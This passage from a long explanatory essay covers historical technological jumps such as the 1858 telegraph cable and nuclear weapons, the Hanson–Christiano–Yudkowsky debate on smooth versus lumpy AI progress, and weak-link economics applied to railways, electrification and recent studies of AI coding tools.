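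The same formula gives the improvement a technology needs to qualify for the table. A jump equal to a century of progress requires a sevenfold improvement on the slow trend and an improvement by a factor of about 400 trillion on the fast one. A field that already improves as quickly as computing does will therefore almost never have a century-sized jump, however startling its new products are. This may partly explain why seven of the nine robust jumps since 1900 had happened by 1960.

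Whether that is a fault depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Years are a good unit for a forecaster worried about warning time, since a jump of 116 years means that people who expected a century to prepare have none. The factor of ten is more informative for a forecaster who wants to know how different the new technology is from the old, and it is the same in both cases.

The answer also depends on what curve the forecaster draws through the past. AI Impacts expected either a straight line or steady percentage growth unless the record clearly showed something else. By those curves the *Great Eastern*, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was about 400 years early. But the size of British warships had been following a steeper curve, one that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve she was only 11 to 13 years early, and the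 warships themselves had no jumps at all. (No infinite ship appeared.)

The method doesn't work for a measure that starts at zero, because the first unit equals infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes such cases, and gives the example of a brand of scooter on its first day of production.

### A broken cable and a bomb

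The two largest modern jumps in the table are the 1858 telegraph cable and the nuclear bomb. They would be close together in a ranking of inventions by years of progress.

Before the transatlantic telegraph cable, messages between New York and London went by ship and took more than a week. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*, which measures the time to send a 140-character message, the cable was 2,085 years ahead of the previous trend. But its signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them, and Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took about 16 hours to send. Grace calculated that at that rate, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), the cable had carried only 400 messages when an engineer raised the voltage to strengthen the signal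 and destroyed the insulation.

For the next eight years, messages went by ship again. The 1866 cable was a smaller jump, at 1,335 years, but it kept working, and it was the one that affected markets on both sides of the ocean. The *Great Eastern*, which had failed to make money as a passenger ship, laid the cable.

Even the 1866 cable does not show up as a jump in broader measures, such as how much information people can send multiplied by how far they can send it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of more than ten years in that product between 1840 and 2015, a period that includes both cables. The group has since warned of uncorrected errors in the data, though it thinks the conclusion holds. Telegraphs already worked on land but not across the Atlantic, so a measure that covered only the Atlantic was bound to jump once they worked there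 too.

Nuclear weapons also brought a jump in one measure, explosive power per unit of weight, but no apparent jump in another, explosive power per dollar. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised the power of explosives from roughly half that of TNT, by weight, to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that in 1946 the explosive power of a ton of TNT cost about $16,800 in a newly built nuclear bomb, in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 with development costs spread over the first nine bombs. A ton of TNT itself had cost about $10,500 in 1920. The comparison is rough, because the nuclear figures cover a whole weapon and the TNT figure covers only the explosive.

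Nuclear weapons changed more than the cost figures suggest. One aircraft could now do to a city what had taken a whole bombing campaign, and cost per ton of TNT doesn't measure that. Still, the balance of power changed more slowly than one might expect from the 7,000-year figure. The United States was the only country with the bomb for just over four years, from July 1945 to August 1949. As late as 1948, it had fewer than a hundred bombs and slow aircraft to carry them. People still dispute whether it could have forced the Soviet Union to do anything.

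The number of years of progress in a jump is a poor guide to how much the jump changed. The atomic bomb mattered because its energy per kilogram removed a real limit on what one aircraft could destroy, and because it worked every time and kept improving. The 1858 transatlantic cable also removed a real limit, but it stopped working after a few weeks.

AI Impacts found that jumps were most common in features that are good to have but are not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, which fits these cases. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. The six trends that came closer to what people wanted the product for, such as cotton cleaned per worker, had two jumps in total. The exact ratio is unreliable because six trends is a small sample, and ships and tall structures account for roughly half of all the jumps in the study.

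There is good reason to expect the pattern, though, because a builder can push one feature very far by giving up others. The Paris Gun sent shells 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile. It did so because the German army wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away and accepted small shells, poor aim and barrels that wore out quickly. Those drawbacks would have lowered its score on a measure of how useful a gun was.

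### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

AI Impacts had gone looking for jumps, so it couldn't say how common they were. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to find out by taking fifty technologies from Wikipedia's pages on the history of technology, which had been compiled for another purpose. He read about each one and judged whether its progress had ever been discontinuous. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18.

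He rated 12 of the discontinuities as big (24 percent of the fifty), including aviation, printing, radar, transistors and aluminium production. He reckoned that if a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the share would fall to 4 in 50, or 8 percent. That suggests the group's 32 percent is an upper bound, as the group said it was. These estimates don't establish whether any of the figures is a fair starting point for a forecast about a new technology.

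Sempere based his verdicts mostly on Wikipedia entries, and he warned that someone with his interests might see discontinuities too readily. The 18 technologies he judged to have had no discontinuity oddly include perpetual motion machines, which have never progressed at all.

A member of the AI Impacts team pointed out that some of the categories are much wider than others. "Robotics" covers hundreds of technologies, while "condoms" covers one. Even if jumps are rare in individual technologies, a wide category will probably contain one, so the rate for categories overstates the rate for technologies. To check, Sempere sorted his list into broad and narrow categories. Big discontinuities turned up in 24 percent of each group, but medium-sized ones were more common in the broad group, at 29 percent against 10. There are too few cases for this to settle much. The same team member noted that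 AI Impacts had already examined seven of the technologies that Sempere thought plausibly had big jumps and had confirmed three, roughly the third that Sempere had guessed.

Another reader thought the exercise was close to useless. He argued that with enough archives and hindsight, a historian can make anything look continuous, including the Industrial Revolution, because some specialist was tracking a number that rose gradually. He suggested asking instead whether the effects were sudden for other people who had to make decisions. The Aztecs, for example, felt the effects of large ships suddenly, even if shipbuilders had improved them gradually.

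Sempere denied that he had been smoothing things over, and gave the example of radar. It went through several versions during the Second World War, each less bad than the last, but he still counted it as a discontinuity because it improved fast enough to make German submarines much less effective. That is a fair defence of his count, but the reader was right that whether a change is sudden depends on who is observing it. A forecaster who wants to know whether governments or firms will be surprised should look at what they are watching as well as at the technical record.

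### Lumps, and the weak versions that come first

Hanson approaches the same problem through lumpiness, his term for how much of total progress comes from a few large steps rather than many small ones. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he explained why lumpiness matters so much for forecasts, using the example of human-level AI that is on average two centuries away. If it will arrive in a single lump at an unpredictable time, the chance of it arriving is about one in 200 every year, including next year, which is high enough to justify preparing now. If it will come from many small steps, it will take roughly two centuries, give or take ten percent, and the chance of it arriving next year is close to zero.

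Hanson thought the second picture was nearer the truth. He recalled a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which speed or energy efficiency rose fairly smoothly and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total rise. The AI Impacts data support this view. On average, 14 percent of the progress in a trend came from large robust jumps, though the share was 38 percent in trends that had at least one. Hanson accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, was a lump, but he said it was no bigger than the lumps of the previous seventy years of computing.

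His other evidence was citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones. A big advance should collect more citations than a small one. Most papers have few, and the most cited papers account for a fairly small share of the total. This distribution looks much the same in every academic field. Unlike most people in this dispute, Hanson has named evidence that could change his mind. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he said that unusually lumpy citations in recent machine-learning research could do so.

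But the similarity across fields is a reason to doubt citations as a measure of progress. Physics led to the atomic bomb, yet by Hanson's account its citations are no lumpier than those of other fields. Either physics advances in steps of the same sizes as every other subject, or citations mostly reflect academics' citing habits. If they mostly reflect habits, machine learning could take an enormous step and its citations might still look normal. Locomotive speeds are better evidence because they don't depend on who gets the credit.

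Low lumpiness also narrows the range of possible dates, but it doesn't give a specific one. Hanson needed a separate estimate of how far along the field was, so he relied on experienced researchers, who told him in 2019 that they were not close.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has a more causal argument for smooth progress. Before anyone builds a machine that does a job extremely well, somebody will usually have built one that does it slightly worse. If the job is valuable, people will already be using the worse machine and will have spent a lot of money improving it. The excellent machine therefore replaces one that is nearly as good, and the world has had time to adjust. On this view, a leap needs a special explanation, such as a sudden flood of money or a reason a weaker version can't exist.

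Physics helps explain why nuclear weapons were a jump. Christiano observes in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that there are only a few kinds of stored energy, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear. A chain reaction also either sustains itself or doesn't, so nobody could have sold a cheaper bomb that was a little weaker or less reliable. An early nuclear bomb could be worse only by being expensive, and it was. Christiano estimated that it took about four years to make the weapons and another four for them to overtake conventional explosives by a wide margin, at a time when the economy took about twenty years to double. He said his view made no strong prediction about this case.

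Yudkowsky accepts that weak versions come first, but doubts that they have to earn much money, or change much, before a strong one arrives. Chimpanzees, for example, are in some ways only slightly worse than humans at thinking, but they have no space programme. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky also said that someone can always draw a straight line afterwards, once they know which graph to use. Christiano answered that if he was right about smoothness, he should be able to name many of the smooth lines in advance and predict them better than Yudkowsky, and he offered to bet on almost anything. Yudkowsky expected them to agree about most near-term events, because both would extrapolate straight-line trends while they lasted. This makes it very hard to tell which view is right until it is too late for the answer to matter.

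The first Atlantic flight shows how steady progress in a technology can produce a sudden jump in a record. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. But it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aircraft speed and range grew steadily over the next sixteen years, with no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic because no aircraft could fly far enough. When range reached about 1,600 miles in 1919, aircraft could make the crossing, and the record reflected all sixteen years of speed gains at once.

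So Christiano's weak versions existed, and people were improving them, but anyone who watched only Atlantic crossings would not have seen the jump coming. The same was true of the 1957 missile. A missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to fly unpowered across the ocean, so the first one to cross was certain to break the record by a wide margin. Grace thought someone watching rockets could have predicted this. A forecaster can therefore ask whether a weak version of a new technology could do a small part of the job, as a slow locomotive could pull a light train, or whether the technology has to reach some threshold before it can do any of the job. If there is a threshold, the forecaster should track how far the technology is from reaching it.

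### What happens after the jump

Some of the events in the table were over as soon as they happened, while others began a period of fast progress. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has made a similar distinction between two claims about AI. One is that very capable systems will arrive suddenly, with little between them and much weaker ones. The other is that progress will become explosive after they arrive. People often defend the first claim with arguments for the second. If an AI could improve itself, that would be a reason to expect fast progress after it exists, but not to expect the first such AI to come as a surprise.

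The historical cases include nearly every combination of jumps and changes in the rate of progress. After the superconductor of 1987, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. After the *Great Eastern*, shipbuilders took about forty years to build a larger ship. The printing press produced no clear jump in the number of books, though the data have only one point every fifty or a hundred years. But the time it took book production to double fell from 104 years to 43, and in the long run that faster growth mattered more than most of the jumps in the table.

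Grace noticed that jumps and changes of pace tend to go together. Progress sped up or slowed down sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She inferred that someone who sees a jump should expect more fast progress, and warned that this was a quick observation that needed checking. Part of the overlap probably comes from the method. When a trend speeds up, the first points on the faster path lie well above the old line, and AI Impacts generally waited until the third point before it started a new line, so a change of pace alone would often register as a jump.

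### One AI test and an index of many

AI models' scores on the ARC-AGI-3 test jumped in 2026. The test is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. In the April revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave 0.5 percent as the best score of any leading model at the launch in March. The foundation later reported 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, July) and 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 3 September).

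Over the same months, a broader measure rose at about its usual rate. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores the leading models on a single scale. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch's September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra* gives 167 for the newer model. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch estimated in September 2026 for the trend since September 2024.

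The two results are compatible, as an invented example shows. Suppose the index rises 15 points a year, and each extra point doubles a model's odds of solving a task on some hard test. In the first half-year, the score rises from 0.003 percent to 0.5 percent, and people conclude that AI can't do it. In the next half-year, the same rise in the index takes the score to 48 percent. Half a year later it is above 99 percent, and the test can no longer measure progress. The underlying ability rose steadily throughout, but the score jumped because the test can register progress only in a narrow band of difficulty.

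People who design tests also tend to make them slightly too hard for current models, because a test that current models pass is not worth publishing. Scores on new tests therefore start near zero, where a modest gain in ability can multiply them many times over. An index combines many tests whose scores jump at different times, so at any moment some are near zero and others are near the maximum.

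By AI Impacts' measure, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 has hardly jumped. From March to July it rose by about 7 points a month. At that pace, the further rise to 62.7 percent would have taken over four months. It took less than six weeks, so the jump was equal to about three months of progress at the earlier pace. This calculation assumes a steady rise in points because steady percentage growth would have put the September score above 100 percent, which is impossible.

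The score also depends partly on the software around the model. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent when the foundation connected it to the test through a different program that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the 62.7 percent score for comparisons with other models.

The index can also miss important jumps, because a sudden gain in an ability that few of its tests cover would barely change the score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. This happened without a single large jump, and at the newer pace the index gains in a little over six months what used to take a year. Neither the index nor the puzzles can measure how much useful work that adds.

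## How a gain in one task becomes a gain for the whole economy

In the chair workshop, a glue that cut four hours of work to one raised output by only 43 percent, because the other six hours on each chair took as long as before. The same thing happens in an economy. A forecaster estimating what a gain in one task is worth to the whole economy has to know how large the task is and what people do when it becomes cheap.

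### Shares and ceilings

Economists usually start from a rule that Charles Hulten proved in 1978. For a small improvement in one task,

gain in total output ≈ the task's share of total cost × the task's gain in productivity.

If a task makes up 10 percent of costs and becomes 10 percent more productive, total output rises by about 1 percent. For a whole industry, the share is its sales divided by national output. By this rule, equal productivity gains in power generation and hairdressing would raise total output equally if the two industries had equal shares, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of the rule.

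Hulten's theorem is exact only for tiny changes, and forecasters mostly care about big ones. For those, a common choice is the weak-link formula:

Y = 1 / (s₁/A₁ + s₂/A₂ + … + sₙ/Aₙ)

Y is output compared with its old level, each s is a task's original share of cost, and each A is how many times as productive the task has become. In the workshop, gluing had a share of 0.4 and became four times as productive, while everything else had a share of 0.6 and stayed the same. The sum is 0.4/4 + 0.6/1 = 0.7, and 1 divided by 0.7 is 1.43, so output is 1.43 times its old level. The other work on the chair is the weak link, a necessary task that limits total output because it has not improved.

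Suppose a task with a 10 percent share becomes ten times as productive. The formula gives 1 / (0.9 + 0.01), so output rises by about 10 percent. If the task becomes infinitely productive, output rises by about 11 percent, only about one percentage point more.

The gain is larger if people can easily substitute the cheaper task for others. Economists measure this ease by the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is one, a case known as Cobb-Douglas, people use so much more of the cheaper task that its share of spending stays the same. Output is then multiplied by A to the power s. The same tenfold gain therefore multiplies output by 10 to the power 0.1, a rise of 26 percent, and output can keep rising without limit as A grows.

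| Task's share of cost | Task's productivity | Output, weak links | Output, Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | Up 0.9% | Up 1.0% |
| 10% | 10 times | Up 10% | Up 26% |
| 10% | Unlimited | Up 11% | Unlimited |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times | 7.9 times |
| 90% | Unlimited | 10 times | Unlimited |

The two formulas give almost the same result for the small gain in the first row, which is why Hulten's rule works for small gains even when the elasticity is unknown. But the elasticity matters a great deal for large gains.

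The 11 percent ceiling depends on how easily tasks can substitute for one another and whether workers can move between them. The weak-link formula fits an economy that needs its tasks in fixed proportions but lets workers move from the improved task to the others, or one in which workers stay in their tasks and the elasticity of substitution is one half. If the elasticity is one half and workers can move, the ceiling is 23 percent.

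With weak links, a task's share of costs also shrinks as the task improves. After the tenfold gain, the task that made up 10 percent of costs makes up only 1.1 percent. A second tenfold gain adds only about 1 percent to output. A 20 percent improvement in every task would add 20 percent to output, more than an infinite improvement in this one task.

### What the railways saved

Historians have applied similar arithmetic to real technologies. In the early 1960s, many of them thought that railways had been indispensable to American growth. The economic historian Robert Fogel asked what the country would have lost without them. He estimated the cost of sending the freight that railways carried in 1890 by river, canal and wagon instead, and subtracted the cost of sending it by rail. The difference is called the social saving. In a survey of the method, Tim Leunig calls Fogel's study its pioneering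 application to technological change. He also compares the method with growth accounting, which divides growth among its sources.

Wagon transport was expensive in Fogel's imagined America without railroads. According to National Review, he reckoned that farming would have been unprofitable more than about forty miles from a navigable waterway. But 76 percent of the farmland of 1890 lay within forty miles of one, counting abandoned canals. He also considered adding about 5,000 miles of canals.

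According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux*, Fogel estimated that railways contributed at most 5 percent of gross national product in 1890. An economy growing by 4 percent a year makes up a loss of that size in about fifteen months. The estimate is an upper limit partly because Fogel kept the amount of freight fixed, whereas people would have avoided some of the expense by shipping less if transport had cost more. The total is small because Fogel compared railways with canals. Railways were vastly better than wagons for long hauls, but over much of the country they replaced boats.

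Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?*, an essay by a teacher who assigns Fogel's 1962 paper to business students, concludes that people can easily overstate the benefits of new things. Fogel's critics thought he had understated the benefits of railroads. Paul David, another economic historian, pointed out that by Fogel's own figures the extra canals would have returned more than 50 percent a year to society. Returns that high are possible, but Fogel may also have set the cost of the canals too low. Other critics doubted that canals could have carried the extra traffic at the old rates.

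A deeper objection is that the method assumes the rest of the economy stays the same. Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck, in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (2016), instead used the effect of railways on land values. They estimated that removing the railways in 1890 would have cut the value of farmland by 60 percent, a loss of about 3 percent of national output a year, which is close to Fogel's estimate. But Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg later studied manufacturing and estimated that aggregate productivity would have fallen by roughly a quarter.

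The large gap comes mostly from Hulten's assumption that workers and capital already produce as much where they are as they would anywhere else. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that they did not. Railways helped factories expand in places where an extra worker added more to output than he cost, so national output rose by more than the saving on freight. A forecaster who multiplies a share by a cost saving leaves out this extra gain, which may have been most of the railways' effect.

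### Steam engines and electric motors

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Its local effect was a large saving in fuel, since it burned less than half as much coal as earlier engines. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), Nicholas Crafts used growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to the growth of output per worker in Britain. Until 1830 it added no more than about 0.02 percentage points a year, which comes to less than 1.5 percent over seventy years. The contribution rose to about 0.2 points a year between 1830 and 1850 and peaked at about 0.4 between 1850 and 1870, roughly 80 to 100 years after the patent.

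Britain had few steam engines in 1800. They supplied about 35,000 horsepower, compared with about two million in 1870. Early engines burned so much coal that a mill owner with a good river often did better to keep his water wheel. High-pressure engines, railways and steamships changed that after 1850. Growth accounting may miss some of steam's indirect effects, as Fogel's method did for railways, but a few thousand engines probably could not have transformed national output by 1800.

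Electricity took less time to spread, but it still took decades. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) traces its adoption in American factories. Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the factories' mechanical power. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity grew unusually fast in the following decade. David found that the growth of motor capacity could account statistically for about half of that acceleration.

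In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts. Belts ran from the shafts to the machines, so machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, and buildings had several floors to keep the shafts short. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept everything else. This saved some fuel, but the larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. These changes usually required a new factory, so owners whose old one still worked well had good reason to wait.

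In the weak-link formula, a better motor by itself improves only the task of supplying power, which was a small part of a factory's costs. The new layout improved handling, building and maintenance too. The main change over those forty years was that electricity made more tasks cheaper.

### When a local feature does spread

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave a general account of such cases in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995). A general purpose technology has uses in many industries, keeps improving for a long time, and makes invention more productive in the industries that use it. The last property overcomes weak links and spreads the improvement, because people in each industry work on the tasks that the original inventor never touched. For example, a better motor makes it worth redesigning a sewing machine, and sales of the redesigned machines pay for further work on motors.

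The same account explains why the spread is slow. The firm that makes the motor doesn't collect most of the profit from a redesigned factory, and the factory owner isn't paid for making motor research worthwhile. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that both sides will therefore tend to invest too little and too late.

These technologies are hard to recognise early. Forecasters can measure how fast a technology is improving and count the industries trying it, but both measures would have been discouraging for steam in 1800, when it was mainly used to pump mines and drive some mills. A technology's effect on invention is even harder to observe, because it depends on inventions that other people have not yet made. By the time the evidence is good, as it was for electric motors in the 1920s, a forecast is of little use.

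Economists have also compiled their lists of general purpose technologies by looking back at successes. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power has never been that cheap. If it had been, and if generating electricity took 2 percent of all costs, the weak-link formula would give a gain of about 2 percent. To predict a much larger gain, a forecaster in 1954 would have had to name things people would do with free electricity that they weren't already doing with cheap electricity. This test is useful for any candidate technology, but it can produce false negatives, since few people in 1885 could have described a single-storey factory with a motor on every machine.

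### When the shares move

Hulten's rule uses the shares from before the change. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, worked out how much this matters for large changes, including the oil shocks of the 1970s. When oil became scarce, people could not easily do without it, so its price soared and they spent more of their income on it. Oil's share of world output rose from about 2 percent in 1970 to about 7.5 percent around 1980, according to NBER's *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*. A better approximation than Hulten's uses the average of the old and new shares, here 4.75 percent, which makes the estimated loss more than twice as large. In their full calculation, Baqaee and Farhi almost tripled the estimated effect on world output.

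Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017) gave a favorable account of an earlier version of this result. Rapid rises in oil prices had preceded almost every American recession, and they seemed to do more harm than the size of the oil industry could explain.

The weak-link formula has the same asymmetry: a small task can lower output much more by getting worse than it can raise output by improving. If a task with a 2 percent share becomes infinitely productive, output rises by 2 percent, but if the task becomes a tenth as productive, output falls by 15 percent. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the growth economist Charles Jones (2026) argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because someone who uses AI to hack the financial system has to break only one link.

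Over longer periods, a growing share of spending goes to whatever improves slowly. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. His standard example was a string quartet, which takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago, while almost everything else has become cheaper to make. Baqaee and Farhi estimated that such shifts reduced total American productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points. Computing, by contrast, improved quickly. In slides for a talk at the Hoover Institution (2025), Jones put information technology's share of national output at roughly 2 to 3 percent over the past forty years. People bought far more computing, but its price fell so fast that the share of income they spent on it rose little.

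New goods pose a separate measurement problem, because statisticians measure growth by comparing prices from one year to the next, and a new good has no earlier price. William Nordhaus showed in the 1990s that standard price indexes had left out most of the fall in the cost of light since 1800, because they tracked candles, gas and bulbs rather than the light people got from them. So some of the growth that seems to be missing from the historical record may have happened without being measured.

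Weak-link models also have trouble accounting for new goods. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a fixed list of tasks, so a satellite-guided tractor counts as a better way to till the soil, not as a new task. If every task is essential, adding a new one can easily reduce output in the model, even when it comes from a useful invention such as the telephone. They tried adding a layer of new products and reported that it gave many of the same predictions, but they left it out because it made the model much more complicated.

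### The last human tasks

The choice of shares can matter more than the choice of formula. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem to estimate how much AI would add over a decade. He estimated that AI would affect tasks worth about 5 percent of the economy and cut their cost by about 14 percent, which gives a total gain of roughly 0.7 percent, or less than 0.1 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned his empirical choices and, using much the same method, got 0.7 points a year, at least seven times his figure. Jones and Tonetti cite both estimates.

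Jones and Tonetti divide the growth of American productivity since 1950 among several sources, including the shift of tasks from people to machines. A firm makes the switch when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so it gains nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. After 24 years, that difference doubles the machine's productivity relative to the worker's. A forecaster who looks for large effects at the time of adoption would miss the changes that Jones and Tonetti think produced most of the growth.

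Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of productivity growth in American private business up to 2023 would have disappeared if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950. They warn in their March 2026 draft that the figures may change. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation, though that is a broader measure. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated in each year, an approach they call a "heroic measurement".

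They then run the model forward with automation of both production and research. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. The infinity shouldn't be taken literally, but it takes decades to arrive because, even with very fast automation, growth explodes in their model only once machines have taken over the last of the weak links.

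The formula explains the wait, because the tasks machines can't do limit total output. If machines do 90 percent of the work at no cost, output can rise to at most ten times its old level. At 99 percent the limit is a hundred times, and at 100 percent there is no limit. The long-run forecast therefore depends heavily on the last few tasks to be automated, which people know least about. In Jones's example, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Most research today needs people for such decisions, and the growth model can't predict whether AI will change that.

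*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take these bottlenecks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a reply to Jones, accepts much of his reasoning but predicts earlier automation and therefore growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, against 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. The historical record can't easily decide between these views, because people did a large part of the work in every economy it covers. It provides little evidence about what happens when the last human tasks are automated, much as fifty years of Moore's law provided little evidence about what would happen if researchers thought twice as fast.

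### Ten months at a software company

Software is useful for studying weak links because developers leave dated records at nearly every stage. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it into the main code.

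*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. But some of that rise might have happened without AI, perhaps because everyone was chasing the same target. Developers took up AI tools at different times, so the study isolated AI's effect by comparing the change in each developer's output after they started using the tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

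Their main estimate from this comparison is that output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Output jumped by about 12 percent when developers started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Two stricter methods also gave average gains of only about 14 to 18 percent, neither of them statistically significant. The company paid for unlimited AI use, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry. The gain was 12 percent in code repositories created before 2022, which could have been due to chance, and 44 percent in newer ones.

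Review was the weak link. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to handle. The company responded by letting software do more of the checking. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

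So the bottleneck limited output less than a fixed formula would imply, because managers could change how the work was done. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which is some evidence that the code was no worse. But these figures would not show a fault that takes a year to cause trouble, and they don't measure whether the company's customers got anything more.

### From lines of code to software people use

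Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further in a larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who was active on the same date a year earlier. The time gap matters because a developer with no visible AI use in 2025 may have been using it privately. They then compared the two for thirty weeks after adoption.

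They estimated separate effects for three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which do a task alone. In the table below, a commit is a saved bundle of changes, and a release is a packaged version for users.

| Stage of production | Gain from autocomplete | Gain from interactive agents |
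|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Autonomous agents added another 34 percent to commits. The three gains in commits add up to the study's headline figure of 180 percent, and the two gains in releases add up to 30 percent. These totals combine different developers in different years, since the autocomplete users started in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. The release figures are also less reliable. They cover only developers who had released something shortly beforehand, and they range from 29 percent for users of Claude Code to about zero for users of OpenAI's Codex.

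Demirer and colleagues fitted a weak-link model to the autocomplete results. At each stage of the model, the output of the previous stage combines with human effort. The best fit has an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so more code is a very poor substitute for more review. In their model, a 228 percent rise in lines of code produces a 9 percent rise in releases, close to the 10 percent they observed. Even an infinite supply of code would raise releases by only 9.5 percent, so by this calculation autocomplete had already delivered almost all the gain possible from faster code-writing alone.

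Interactive agents nevertheless raised the number of releases by about 20 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the agents' larger effects to their help with later stages, such as preparing changes for review. They expect the gap between writing code and shipping it to narrow as AI takes on more of these stages. This is consistent with what happened at the company studied by He and colleagues, where machines took over most of the reviewing.

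The studies are harder to reconcile on why the gains grew over time. In the study by He and colleagues, a developer's output rose with accumulated use, but they could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models. Demirer and colleagues looked only at people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. These users' gains leveled off, then climbed sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, so the researchers concluded that better models were the main cause. If they are right, experienced users will keep gaining as long as the models improve, whereas gains from practice should flatten once people have learned the tools.

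People may not use more new software even when more is released. Demirer and colleagues counted new products in several software stores and, in three of them, measured how much people used each month's new products during their first three months. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, and the number of new apps on Google's store recovered somewhat after a long decline. Total use of the new products was flat or falling in all three stores where it was measured. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

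Perhaps the extra apps are not very good. Developers still have to find out what people want and polish the product, and AI may not have sped that up much. Or the apps may be fine but users can't find them, because search rankings and word of mouth can promote only so many. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. If users' attention is what limits app use, faster coding won't help, and the hours people have for their phones will limit this measure however good the apps become. Software that companies write for their own use doesn't face that limit, but it doesn't appear in any app store.

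## When improvement speeds up further improvement

AI companies write much of their software for their own use, including the code that trains their models. The models then help write the next version of that code. If each improvement makes the next one come sooner, a gain that begins inside one company could keep raising the rate of growth. This is the strongest reason anyone has given for expecting a local feature to change the long run.

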